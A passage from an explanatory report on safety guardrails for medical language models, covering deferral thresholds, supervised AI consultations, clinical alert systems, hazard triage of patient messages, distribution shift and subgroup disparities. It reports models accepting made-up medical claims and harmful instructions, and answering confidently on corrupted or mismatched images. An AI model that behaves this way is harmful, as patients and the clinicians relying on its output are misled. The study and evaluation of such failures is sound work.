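| Interviews with no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Messages approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct (automated rating) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Favourable rating for overall quality after supervision | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The guardrail worked fairly well. In the interviews where AMIE may have given advice, the rater was never certain that it had. In one of them, AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. But only one person rated each interview, and raters can disagree. Three raters who labelled earlier AMIE conversations turn by turn agreed on 80% of the turns.

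The comparison with clinicians is weak evidence of how they perform in their ordinary work, because they had no training in this unusual task and doctors in particular learn to link their questions to a diagnosis. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the professions.

Supervision took an estimated 40% less of a doctor's time than a complete text consultation, based on a comparison of this study with an earlier one. Both used simulated patients. AMIE's notes were long, and supervising it took slightly longer than supervising either group of clinicians. In interviews, supervisors described the reviewing and editing as hard work.

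It is less clear whether the supervision made patients safer. Independent doctors judged that the supervisors' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. They also judged that the supervisor had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios. Some edits helped, for instance by correcting invented details or adding better follow-up. The supervisors and raters may also have had different ideas of what a note is for. Even so, a doctor's signature on a draft is weak evidence that the doctor improved it.

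Other ways of working with a model may not save time. The benchmark paper *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer to make them.

### Alerts that interrupt by severity

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check its clinicians' work. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. The tool, AI Consult, runs whenever a clinician leaves an important field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. It returns one of three colours:

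- green, a tick that means no concerns;
- yellow, a bell that the clinician may open or ignore;
- red, a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician makes the final decision in every case. AI Consult reverses the roles in the guardrails from earlier sections, because the model reviews the clinician's output. Its designers still faced the same problem of deciding when a doubt is serious enough to interrupt someone.

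Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how they set the alert thresholds. The main danger was alert fatigue, in which clinicians who get too many alerts start to ignore them all. Early versions gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were real but would have taken too long to fill at a busy clinic, so Penda relaxed that threshold but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. Timing also mattered, because when alerts came only as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

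Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The study covered almost 40,000 visits in early 2025, and independent doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 of them. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The doctors rated written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better documentation. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

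The alerts had little effect in the first month. Clinicians with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as colleagues without it, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed a champion at each clinic and told them how they compared with their peers. The share of unresolved alerts fell substantially. Over the study, the share of visits with an initial red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%.

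Korom and colleagues plausibly interpret this as a sign that clinicians were learning, but 35% is still a lot of interruptions for a category meant for safety-critical problems. The measure is also risky, because clinicians under pressure to clear red alerts may comply with incorrect ones. Penda judged the alerts generally sound and found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but a clinic with a weaker model could not count on the same result. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which erroneous alerts in prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

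A second trial measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomised clinical officers in 16 Kenyan facilities to use the electronic record with or without the model's help. The trial's repository record lists 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. Experts judged the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days.

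Treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not significant, according to the medical education company ReachMD. Reviewers again found better documentation and treatment plans with the tool, and no sign that it was unsafe. Treatment failure was rare in both groups, so the trial could not have detected a small benefit. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting one would take more than 100,000 patients. The University of Birmingham said in its announcement that the results may not apply to richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

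### How many errors are left after review?

The trials suggest that the value of deferral depends heavily on how many errors the clinician catches. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts and 100 of them are wrong (all the figures in this example are assumptions). The system releases 700 drafts unreviewed, with a selective risk of 4%, and defers the other 300. The released drafts contain 28 errors and the deferred ones contain 72. If clinicians catch 90% of the errors they review, then

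errors left = errors released + errors deferred × (1 − catch rate)
= 28 + 72 × 0.10
= 35.2

If clinicians review all 1,000 drafts instead, 100 × (1 − catch rate) errors remain. This is below 35.2 only if they catch more than about 65% of the errors.

If clinicians caught 90% of the errors in whatever they reviewed, reviewing every draft would leave only 10 errors. But at two minutes a draft, that would take more than 33 hours, compared with ten hours for the 300 deferred drafts. Deferral is therefore mainly a way to use limited time well. The next table assumes that the hospital has ten hours of clinicians' time and that the 100 drafts with the highest uncertainty scores contain 40 errors, the top 300 contain 72 and the top 500 contain 88.

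| Drafts reviewed | Errors released unreviewed | Time for each reviewed draft | Catch rate that leaves about 35 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 6 minutes | Impossible |
| 300 | 28 | 2 minutes | 90% |
| 500 | 12 | 72 seconds | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 36 seconds | 65% |

Reviewing only 100 drafts is worse than reviewing 300, however careful the clinicians are, because 60 errors go out unreviewed. Reviewing 500 is better than reviewing 300 if clinicians still catch more than 74% of the errors when they spend 72 seconds on each draft. A hospital could test this by planting known errors in a sample of drafts and timing the reviewers.

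The calculation also shows that deferral leaves fewer errors than a full review only if it makes clinicians more careful. If they catch 60% of errors whether or not a draft carries a warning, deferral leaves about 57 errors and reviewing everything leaves 40. A catch rate below 65% seems quite possible, since even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

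Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct drafts, as AMIE's supervisors sometimes did. If they do this to 1% of the correct drafts they review, deferral leaves about 37 errors, and a full review leaves fewer only if its catch rate is above 71 or 72%. At 5%, the catch rate must exceed 98%. These added errors favor deferral, but the model's error rate does not capture them.

Because errors differ in severity, a hospital could repeat the calculation for dangerous errors alone.

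### False reassurance, queues and urgent cases

In many patient portals, released drafts go to the clinician's inbox, so the clinician reads them before the patient does. The lack of a warning may falsely reassure the clinician. In the example, a clinician who catches half of the 28 released errors misses 14. If the clinician starts to skim drafts because the system has passed them, and catches only a quarter of the errors, 21 remain. A run of good drafts could encourage skimming, much as the mammogram study began with ten correct suggestions to build trust.

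Warnings can lose their effect too. Only 72 of the 300 deferred drafts are wrong, so about three in four warnings are unnecessary. Clinicians who learn this may stop looking closely, which would lower the 90% catch rate. If it fell to 70%, about 50 errors would remain instead of 35. The hospital should measure the catch rate again after a few months, once clinicians are used to the warnings.

Deferral is also limited by how many drafts clinicians can review. If the system defers 300 drafts a day and clinicians can review only 200, the queue grows by 100 a day. After five days, 500 drafts are waiting, which is two and a half days' work. The load also varies between models. The Duke supervisor withheld 0.5% of one model's outputs and 78.5% of another's. If a hospital raises the threshold for deferral to shorten the queue, it will release more errors.

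In urgent cases, waiting for review may do more harm than the error would have done. The woman on methotrexate cannot safely wait two days, even if the system was right to defer her draft. Clinicians should therefore review deferred cases in order of urgency, and consider how doubtful the drafts are only when cases are equally urgent.

Guardrailed AMIE gives no individual advice during the interview, so patients have to wait for a doctor to review the case. The supervising doctors said they wanted more ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly, and they often edited the notes to recommend more urgent care. Vedadi and colleagues also describe Mo, a chat service run by the company Alan, which excludes high-risk conversations and requires a doctor to rate every reply within 15 minutes. This shortens the wait, but a doctor has to be available all the time. A system without that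 staffing could send fixed emergency instructions immediately when a message contains a warning sign, and leave the rest of the reply for review.

### Are the deferred cases harder for clinicians too?

The deferred drafts in the example are six times as likely to be wrong as the released ones, so these cases are harder for the model. They may also be harder for the clinician, which would make a 90% catch rate optimistic. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a computer more often when its output is harder to verify. If so, automation bias would be strongest in the cases where careful review matters most.

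Deferral may make a case feel harder. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians rated difficulty from 1 to 4, and their average rating was 1.17 without AI and 1.27 when the system withheld scores. The difference is small, and the researchers did not test whether it could be due to chance.

A model can also help most in difficult cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without a predictive model. The researchers used the model's confidence as a stand-in for difficulty. With the model's help, pathologists' accuracy rose at every level of confidence, and most in the cases classed as difficult, where a confidence threshold might well have withheld the model's output. But the model was wrong in only 2.3% of the readings that pathologists made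 with its help, so they had few chances to be misled.

### Show the doubtful draft or hide it?

A system that defers a case must either show the clinician the doubtful draft with a warning or hide it. Showing it may save time, because editing a draft can be quicker than starting again and most deferred drafts may be sound, as 228 of the 300 are in the example. The draft may also mention something the clinician would have missed, and the study of respiratory failure suggests that showing nothing also has risks.

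Some evidence suggests that warnings work. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six written cases. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average verdict of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the suggestions (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

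This result is encouraging for displayed uncertainty, although the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than real ones. When several models make the same error, the light could be green beside a wrong answer and make the doctor more confident in it.

The case for hiding the draft is that a warning may not undo the influence of a wrong answer. When Jabbour's group showed clinicians systematically biased predictions in an earlier study, their accuracy fell to 61.7%. Explaining each prediction raised it only to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Clinicians could have used the explanations to detect the bias but mostly did not, though an explanation is not the same as a warning.

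None of these trials compared flagging a doubtful draft with hiding it, so the choice has to depend on the kind of error. Flagging makes sense when the clinician can quickly check the doubtful part against a source, such as a dose against the medication list. Hiding is safer when the doubt concerns a judgement, such as how urgent a message is, because the clinician has nothing to check the draft against. A system that hides a draft should hide all of it and display a notice that the case has not been assessed, so that the clinician doesn't take the missing draft to mean that nothing is wrong.

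One compromise is to show the draft after the clinician has answered, as Strong and colleagues did in a pilot study. In a 2026 trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had the clinician and the AI assess each case independently, then had the AI combine the two assessments. According to *AI Consilium*, clinicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but clinicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

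Clinicians who answer first, however, lose most of the time that a draft would save. They could instead record only the urgency of a message before opening the draft. For the woman with the fever, this would take a few seconds, and the clinician would have marked her message as urgent before reading a reply about the missed dose.

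## Do the guardrails hold for other patients, other hospitals and faulty inputs?

A hospital chooses a threshold on one set of labelled cases and then uses it on others. The new patients may have different illnesses or describe them in different words, and some inputs will be blurred, mismatched or false. When the kind of case changes, researchers call it distribution shift, and the guarantees described earlier assume that it does not happen.

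### One threshold, two hospitals

Suppose hospital A calibrates a system that drafts replies to patients. The hospital sets a 4% limit on selective risk and finds that it can stay within it by releasing every draft with a confidence score of at least 0.8. Hospital B buys the same system and keeps the 0.8 threshold. Each hospital produces 1,000 drafts, with the same distribution of scores (all figures are invented).

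| Confidence score | Drafts at each hospital | Wrong at hospital A | Wrong at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 500 | 10 (2%) | 25 (5%) |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 18 (9%) | 36 (18%) |
| All released drafts | 700 | 28 (4.0%) | 61 (8.7%) |

Coverage is 70% at both hospitals, but selective risk at hospital B is more than double the limit. A score of 0.9 does not correspond to a fixed error rate. In hospital A's labelled cases, about 2% of drafts with such scores were wrong, but that error rate can differ at a hospital with different patients. Staff at hospital B would miss the problem if they tracked only the share of deferred drafts, which is the same at both hospitals.

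The limit can also fail when the error rate at each score stays the same. If hospital B had A's error rate in each band but harder cases, with 300 drafts in the top band and 400 in the next, 42 of its 700 released drafts (6%) would be wrong.

The preprint *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) tested a fixed confidence threshold of 0.8 on five open models that answer questions about medical images. The confidence scores came from two probes trained on ordinary photographs, and the questions came from three collections of scans, pathology slides and other medical images. The system released at least some answers in 28 combinations of model, probe and collection. In 12 of them, more than 20% of the released answers were wrong. A hospital could not have identified these 12 in advance without labelled cases.

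### Real messages from Medicaid patients

*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI tools could detect dangerous situations in messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. The models triage patients by judging whether a message describes a hazard, such as an overdose or a heart problem. They do not judge whether a draft reply is sound.

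The test used 2,000 messages that 1,679 patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio sent between 2023 and 2025. Three doctors labelled each message without seeing the tools' results and found hazards in 165 of them (8.2%). The comparison set contained 41 messages written by doctors, 27 of them with hazards.

Three frontier models received prompts to put safety first and escalate when in doubt. In a second version, the software added eight similar labelled messages from a collection of 1,280. The table shows sensitivity, the share of hazardous messages that each model flagged.

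| Model | Scripted, prompt only | Scripted, with similar messages | Real, prompt only | Real, with similar messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5% | 100% | 29.7% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | 100% | 32.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 74.1% | 1.8% | 2.4% |

With the second version, two of the models caught every hazard in scripted messages but missed about three quarters of the hazards in real ones. A clinic that tested it only on scripted messages would have greatly overestimated how many hazards these models catch.

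Combining Claude and Gemini did not help. Counting a message as flagged if either model flagged it gave a sensitivity of 0.297 and a specificity (the share of harmless messages left unflagged) of 0.869. Claude alone had the same sensitivity, because Gemini flagged almost nothing that Claude had not. Requiring both models to flag a message lowered sensitivity to 0.018.

The researchers also built a four-part guardrail from published recommendations for medical AI. It had a safety prompt, a content filter, the similar messages and a classifier that screened messages first. They assumed the filter would let every message through. A message counted as hazardous only if both the classifier and Claude flagged it. Adding a layer under this rule can lower sensitivity but not raise it, so the combination could catch at most the 21.8% that Claude caught with the similar messages.

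Basu and colleagues required at least 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity before they would consider a tool fit to work without a doctor. They based this standard on the trial of an eye-screening program that US regulators had authorised to work alone. None of the 13 tools met it, nor did any of 217 voting rules or 156 two-stage combinations. Flagging a message whenever at least three tools did gave the best balance, catching 68.5% of hazards and leaving 57.5% of harmless messages unflagged.

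It is less clear why the real messages were so much harder. Basu and colleagues suggest that slang, abbreviations and unstated context made the similar messages less useful. By their counts, slang was more common in real messages than in scripted ones (59.1% against 19.5%), but abbreviations and unstated context were less common. The scripted hazards may simply have been more obvious.

Classifiers trained on messages from the same service also did badly, so unfamiliar patients cannot be the whole explanation. The best classifier had an AUROC of 0.61 for ranking hazardous messages above harmless ones. The doctors mostly agreed about which messages were hazardous, so the text presumably held enough information to tell them apart. The training set may have been too small, with 570 messages and few examples of the rarer hazards.

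One controller's threshold carried over badly to new messages. The controller was trained to treat a missed hazard as far worse than a false alarm, and the researchers set its threshold for high sensitivity using a separate set of 710 messages. On the test messages, it caught 4 of the 165 hazards. With a different setting, it caught 154 but also flagged 91% of the harmless messages. Basu and colleagues attribute the poor calibration on the test messages to distribution shift. But they split the messages at random from the same years, so the small number of hazards in the 710-message set may have contributed as much.

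Two arrangements met a lower standard, under which the tool must catch at least 80% of hazards and a clinician reads every flagged message.

| Per 1,000 messages | Simple classifier with a low threshold | Flagged by at least two of the 13 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Messages for a clinician to read | 729 | 878 |
| Hazards caught | 70.5 (85.5%) | 77.5 (93.9%) |
| Hazards missed | 12 | 5 |

These sensitivities are less impressive given how many messages a clinician would have to read. Reading 729 messages chosen at random would catch about 73% of the hazards, and reading 878 would catch about 88%. The researchers also found the classifier's threshold by searching the test messages, so the classifier would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Messages flagged by at most one tool were still not safe to ignore, since 4.1% of them contained a hazard, half the overall rate.

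The patients in this study used emergency departments about four times as often as the average adult on Medicaid, so the figures may not apply to other services. The gap between scripted and real messages is still a strong reason for a hospital to test a guardrail on its own patients' messages.

### Faulty images and mismatched pairs

Inputs can be faulty at any hospital. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tested four medical models that take both an image and text. The images were chest X-rays, CT scans and retinal photographs. The researchers corrupted the image or the text, or paired an image with text that did not match it.

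Performance fell sharply, and the models gave confident wrong answers. Entropy was only weakly related to correctness in every condition, so an entropy threshold could not reliably pick out those answers.

The paper proposes three responses instead of two. The system answers if the input and answer both seem reliable, requests clarification if the input is corrupted, and abstains if the input is sound but the answer is uncertain. A blurred X-ray can then go back to the radiographer, who may be able to repeat it, while a clear but ambiguous one goes to a radiologist. Yang and Wu's scheme is similar, but its models request missing clinical facts rather than a better input.

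A small network reads the model's hidden states and estimates how reliable the answer is. Its AUROC was up to 6 to 8 points higher than that of the entropy scores, including semantic entropy, and it needed only one answer from the model. It could adapt to new data with fewer than 500 labelled examples. But the entropy scores were weak, so a gain of that size may still leave many errors undetected. The method also works only with open models.

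Models may also answer when the relevant part of the image is missing. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) covered the main lesion in 200 test images and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. The model failed to abstain in 88% of cases and defaulted to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When prompted to describe the image before deciding, it abstained in 72% of cases. This small change brought a large improvement, but a developer would also need to check how often the new prompt makes the model abstain on intact images.

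Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested whether confidence falls when an answer does not depend on the image. Replacing the images with a blank removed 61% of the correct answers, so the five models did use the images overall. But on one collection, some answers stayed the same when the researchers swapped the image for three unrelated photographs. These answers were less accurate than the rest, so their average confidence should have been about 1.7 points lower. P(True) gave them confidence 1.4 points lower. None of the trained probes gave them significantly lower confidence, and two gave them significantly higher confidence.

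A confidence score may therefore not reveal that the system has received another patient's scan. A hard guardrail that compares the patient identifiers on the scan and the request checks for that mistake more directly.

### False details in the prompt

An input can be false even when it is clear and complete. In a 2025 study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, Omar and colleagues gave leading models fictional cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, the models routinely treated the made-up item as real and explained it in confident detail. A one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate cut these errors nearly in half.

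Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a larger study by Omar and colleagues, which tested nine models with more than a million prompts. The false claims were in real discharge summaries, health myths from Reddit and short scenarios written by doctors. One discharge summary recommended cold milk for a patient bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, and several models accepted this as ordinary advice. The researchers concluded that a model's response depends less on whether a claim is true than on its wording.

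Most of the guardrails in this report cannot easily catch such errors. If the patient's record contains a false statement, a summary that repeats it is supported by its source, and all the sampled summaries may repeat it. A rule based on knowledge from outside the record, such as the schema that permits only weekly methotrexate, can still catch the error.

A model may also receive an instruction that would harm the patient. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* describes a Mount Sinai-led test of 20 open models on 601 prepared cases, published in September 2026. Short reminders to verify or escalate unsafe requests lowered the share of harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and the share fell in 19 of the 20 models. The researchers also ran the same case ten times. The model gave the same category of response every time in only 80.4% of these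 sets of ten, and in some of the others it switched between safe and harmful choices, so one safe answer in a test is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

A reminder is very easy to add, so a developer should probably include one. But one harmful choice in every ten cases is far too many to release the system without another check.

### When abstention widens the gap between groups

A guardrail that works well on average can work badly for some patients. In this invented example, a system answers 1,000 questions, 100 of them from a smaller group of patients whose cases it handles less well.

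| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong without abstention | 45 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 65 (6.5%) |
| Answers released | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Wrong among those released | 10 (1.3%) | 14 (28%) | 24 (3%) |

Abstention cuts the overall error rate from 6.5% to 3%, which meets a 4% limit. But in the smaller group of patients, the error rate rises from 20% to 28%, because 44 of the 50 answers the system withholds are correct. The system also answers 50% of this group's questions, compared with 83% for the larger group, so these patients have to wait for a clinician more often.

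This can happen when a model has learned a shortcut that works for most patients but fails for the rest. For example, a model that recognises a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it would confidently miss it in patients who have not been treated yet. Its wrong answers for these patients would score above the threshold, while some right answers would fall below it.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups in classifiers. The paper calls this failure insidious because average accuracy generally rises, so abstention appears to work unless somebody checks each group. Abstention could still work well for models that are equally accurate for all groups before abstaining.

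The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) adds that a model's accuracy without abstention is a strong indicator of how large the gap will become. A hospital can therefore check for a likely gap before it sets a threshold. As a remedy, the survey describes group distributionally robust optimisation, a training method that reduces the error rate of the worst-off group instead of the average, but a hospital that buys a finished model cannot retrain it this way.

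The evidence for generative medical models is thinner. ProbeGuard's error rate varied widely between specialties, but these were groups of exam questions, not patients. Basu and colleagues calculated sensitivity by sex and race, and flagged any group with fewer than 30 hazards as too small to support reliable conclusions. Hispanic patients made up 3.7% of their sample. If hazards were as common among Hispanic patients as among the others, this group sent only about six of the 165 hazardous messages, too few to show whether the tools worked less well for them.

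### What new labels buy

The obvious remedy is to calibrate separately for each hospital and patient group, but this multiplies the number of labelled cases needed. A 4% limit requires at least 74 cases, all answered without error, so five groups need at least 370. To be 95% sure that all five groups meet the limit, the hospital needs 113 cases in each, or 565 in total.

A random sample must be large to include enough answered messages from a small patient group. If a group makes up 4% of patients and the system answers half of their messages, a random sample would need about 3,700 messages to include 74 answered ones from that group. Sampling only that group's messages reduces this to about 148.

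These counts are minimums. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used Learn-then-Test to measure how many answers a hospital could release with a 20% limit on selective risk. They compared setting the threshold with all the labelled questions against training a new confidence probe on half and setting the threshold with the other half. The table shows coverage for one of their probes, with 1,000 labelled questions about radiology images and 2,500 about pathology images.

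| Model | Radiology, threshold only | Radiology, new probe | Pathology, threshold only | Pathology, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 30.5% | 70.0% | 0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.1% | 64.9% | 0% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 38.2% | 52.3% | 0% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 4.4% | 12.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training a new probe helped here, but it could be a mistake with fewer labels. With 500 radiology questions, the procedure certified 48.7% of Qwen's answers when all the labels were used to set the threshold, but only 5.1% when half were used to train a new probe. A hospital can try both approaches on the same labels before choosing one.

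At the stricter error limit of 10%, only a few models qualified, with a coverage of at most 26.9%, and none qualified at 5%. These were fairly small, general-purpose models graded by GPT-5-mini, so a better model might need fewer labels. Skipping the statistical test to save labels is not safe. When a threshold was chosen only because it kept errors to at most 20% on the labelled questions, the error rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 trials, compared with 1 of 210 for certified thresholds.

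Labelled cases also provide less evidence when they are related. The radiology collection had almost 12 questions per image, so a model that misreads one scan may get several answers wrong. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated each image as one case, they could no longer certify any threshold for the unadapted probes across the five models. A hospital should likewise count patients rather than messages if some patients write often.

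Khanmohammadi and colleagues advise a hospital to repeat the labelling and certification after its scanner, case mix or style of question changes. Girish Nadkarni, a senior author on the Mount Sinai studies, argues in ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* that monitoring should continue because developers keep retraining and updating their models.

Software can monitor some things without labels, such as the share of drafts deferred, the average score and the kinds of question patients ask. These measures would reveal a change in the mix of cases, but not the change at hospital B, where the scores looked the same and more drafts were wrong. A clinician has to grade a random sample of released drafts to detect that kind of change.

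Suppose hospital B grades 100 released drafts a month and raises an alarm at nine or more errors. If selective risk is still 4%, the chance of a false alarm is 2% each month. If it has risen to 8.7%, the check detects the rise only about half the time. With 300 drafts and an alarm at 20 or more errors, the false-alarm rate is about the same, but the check detects the rise more than nine times in ten. At two minutes a draft, grading 300 drafts takes a clinician ten hours a month, and each patient group checked separately would add another ten hours.

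After an alarm, the hospital has to collect fresh labels and move the threshold. Reliable labels can take a lot of doctors' time. Basu and colleagues, for example, had three doctors read each of the 1,280 messages in their development set. The new threshold also lowers coverage. At hospital B, 5% of the drafts in the top band are wrong, so to meet the 4% limit the hospital would have to release fewer than 500 drafts instead of 700, leaving clinicians more than 500 to review instead of 300.

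A new threshold would not be enough for the Medicaid service, which first needs a score that ranks hazardous messages better.
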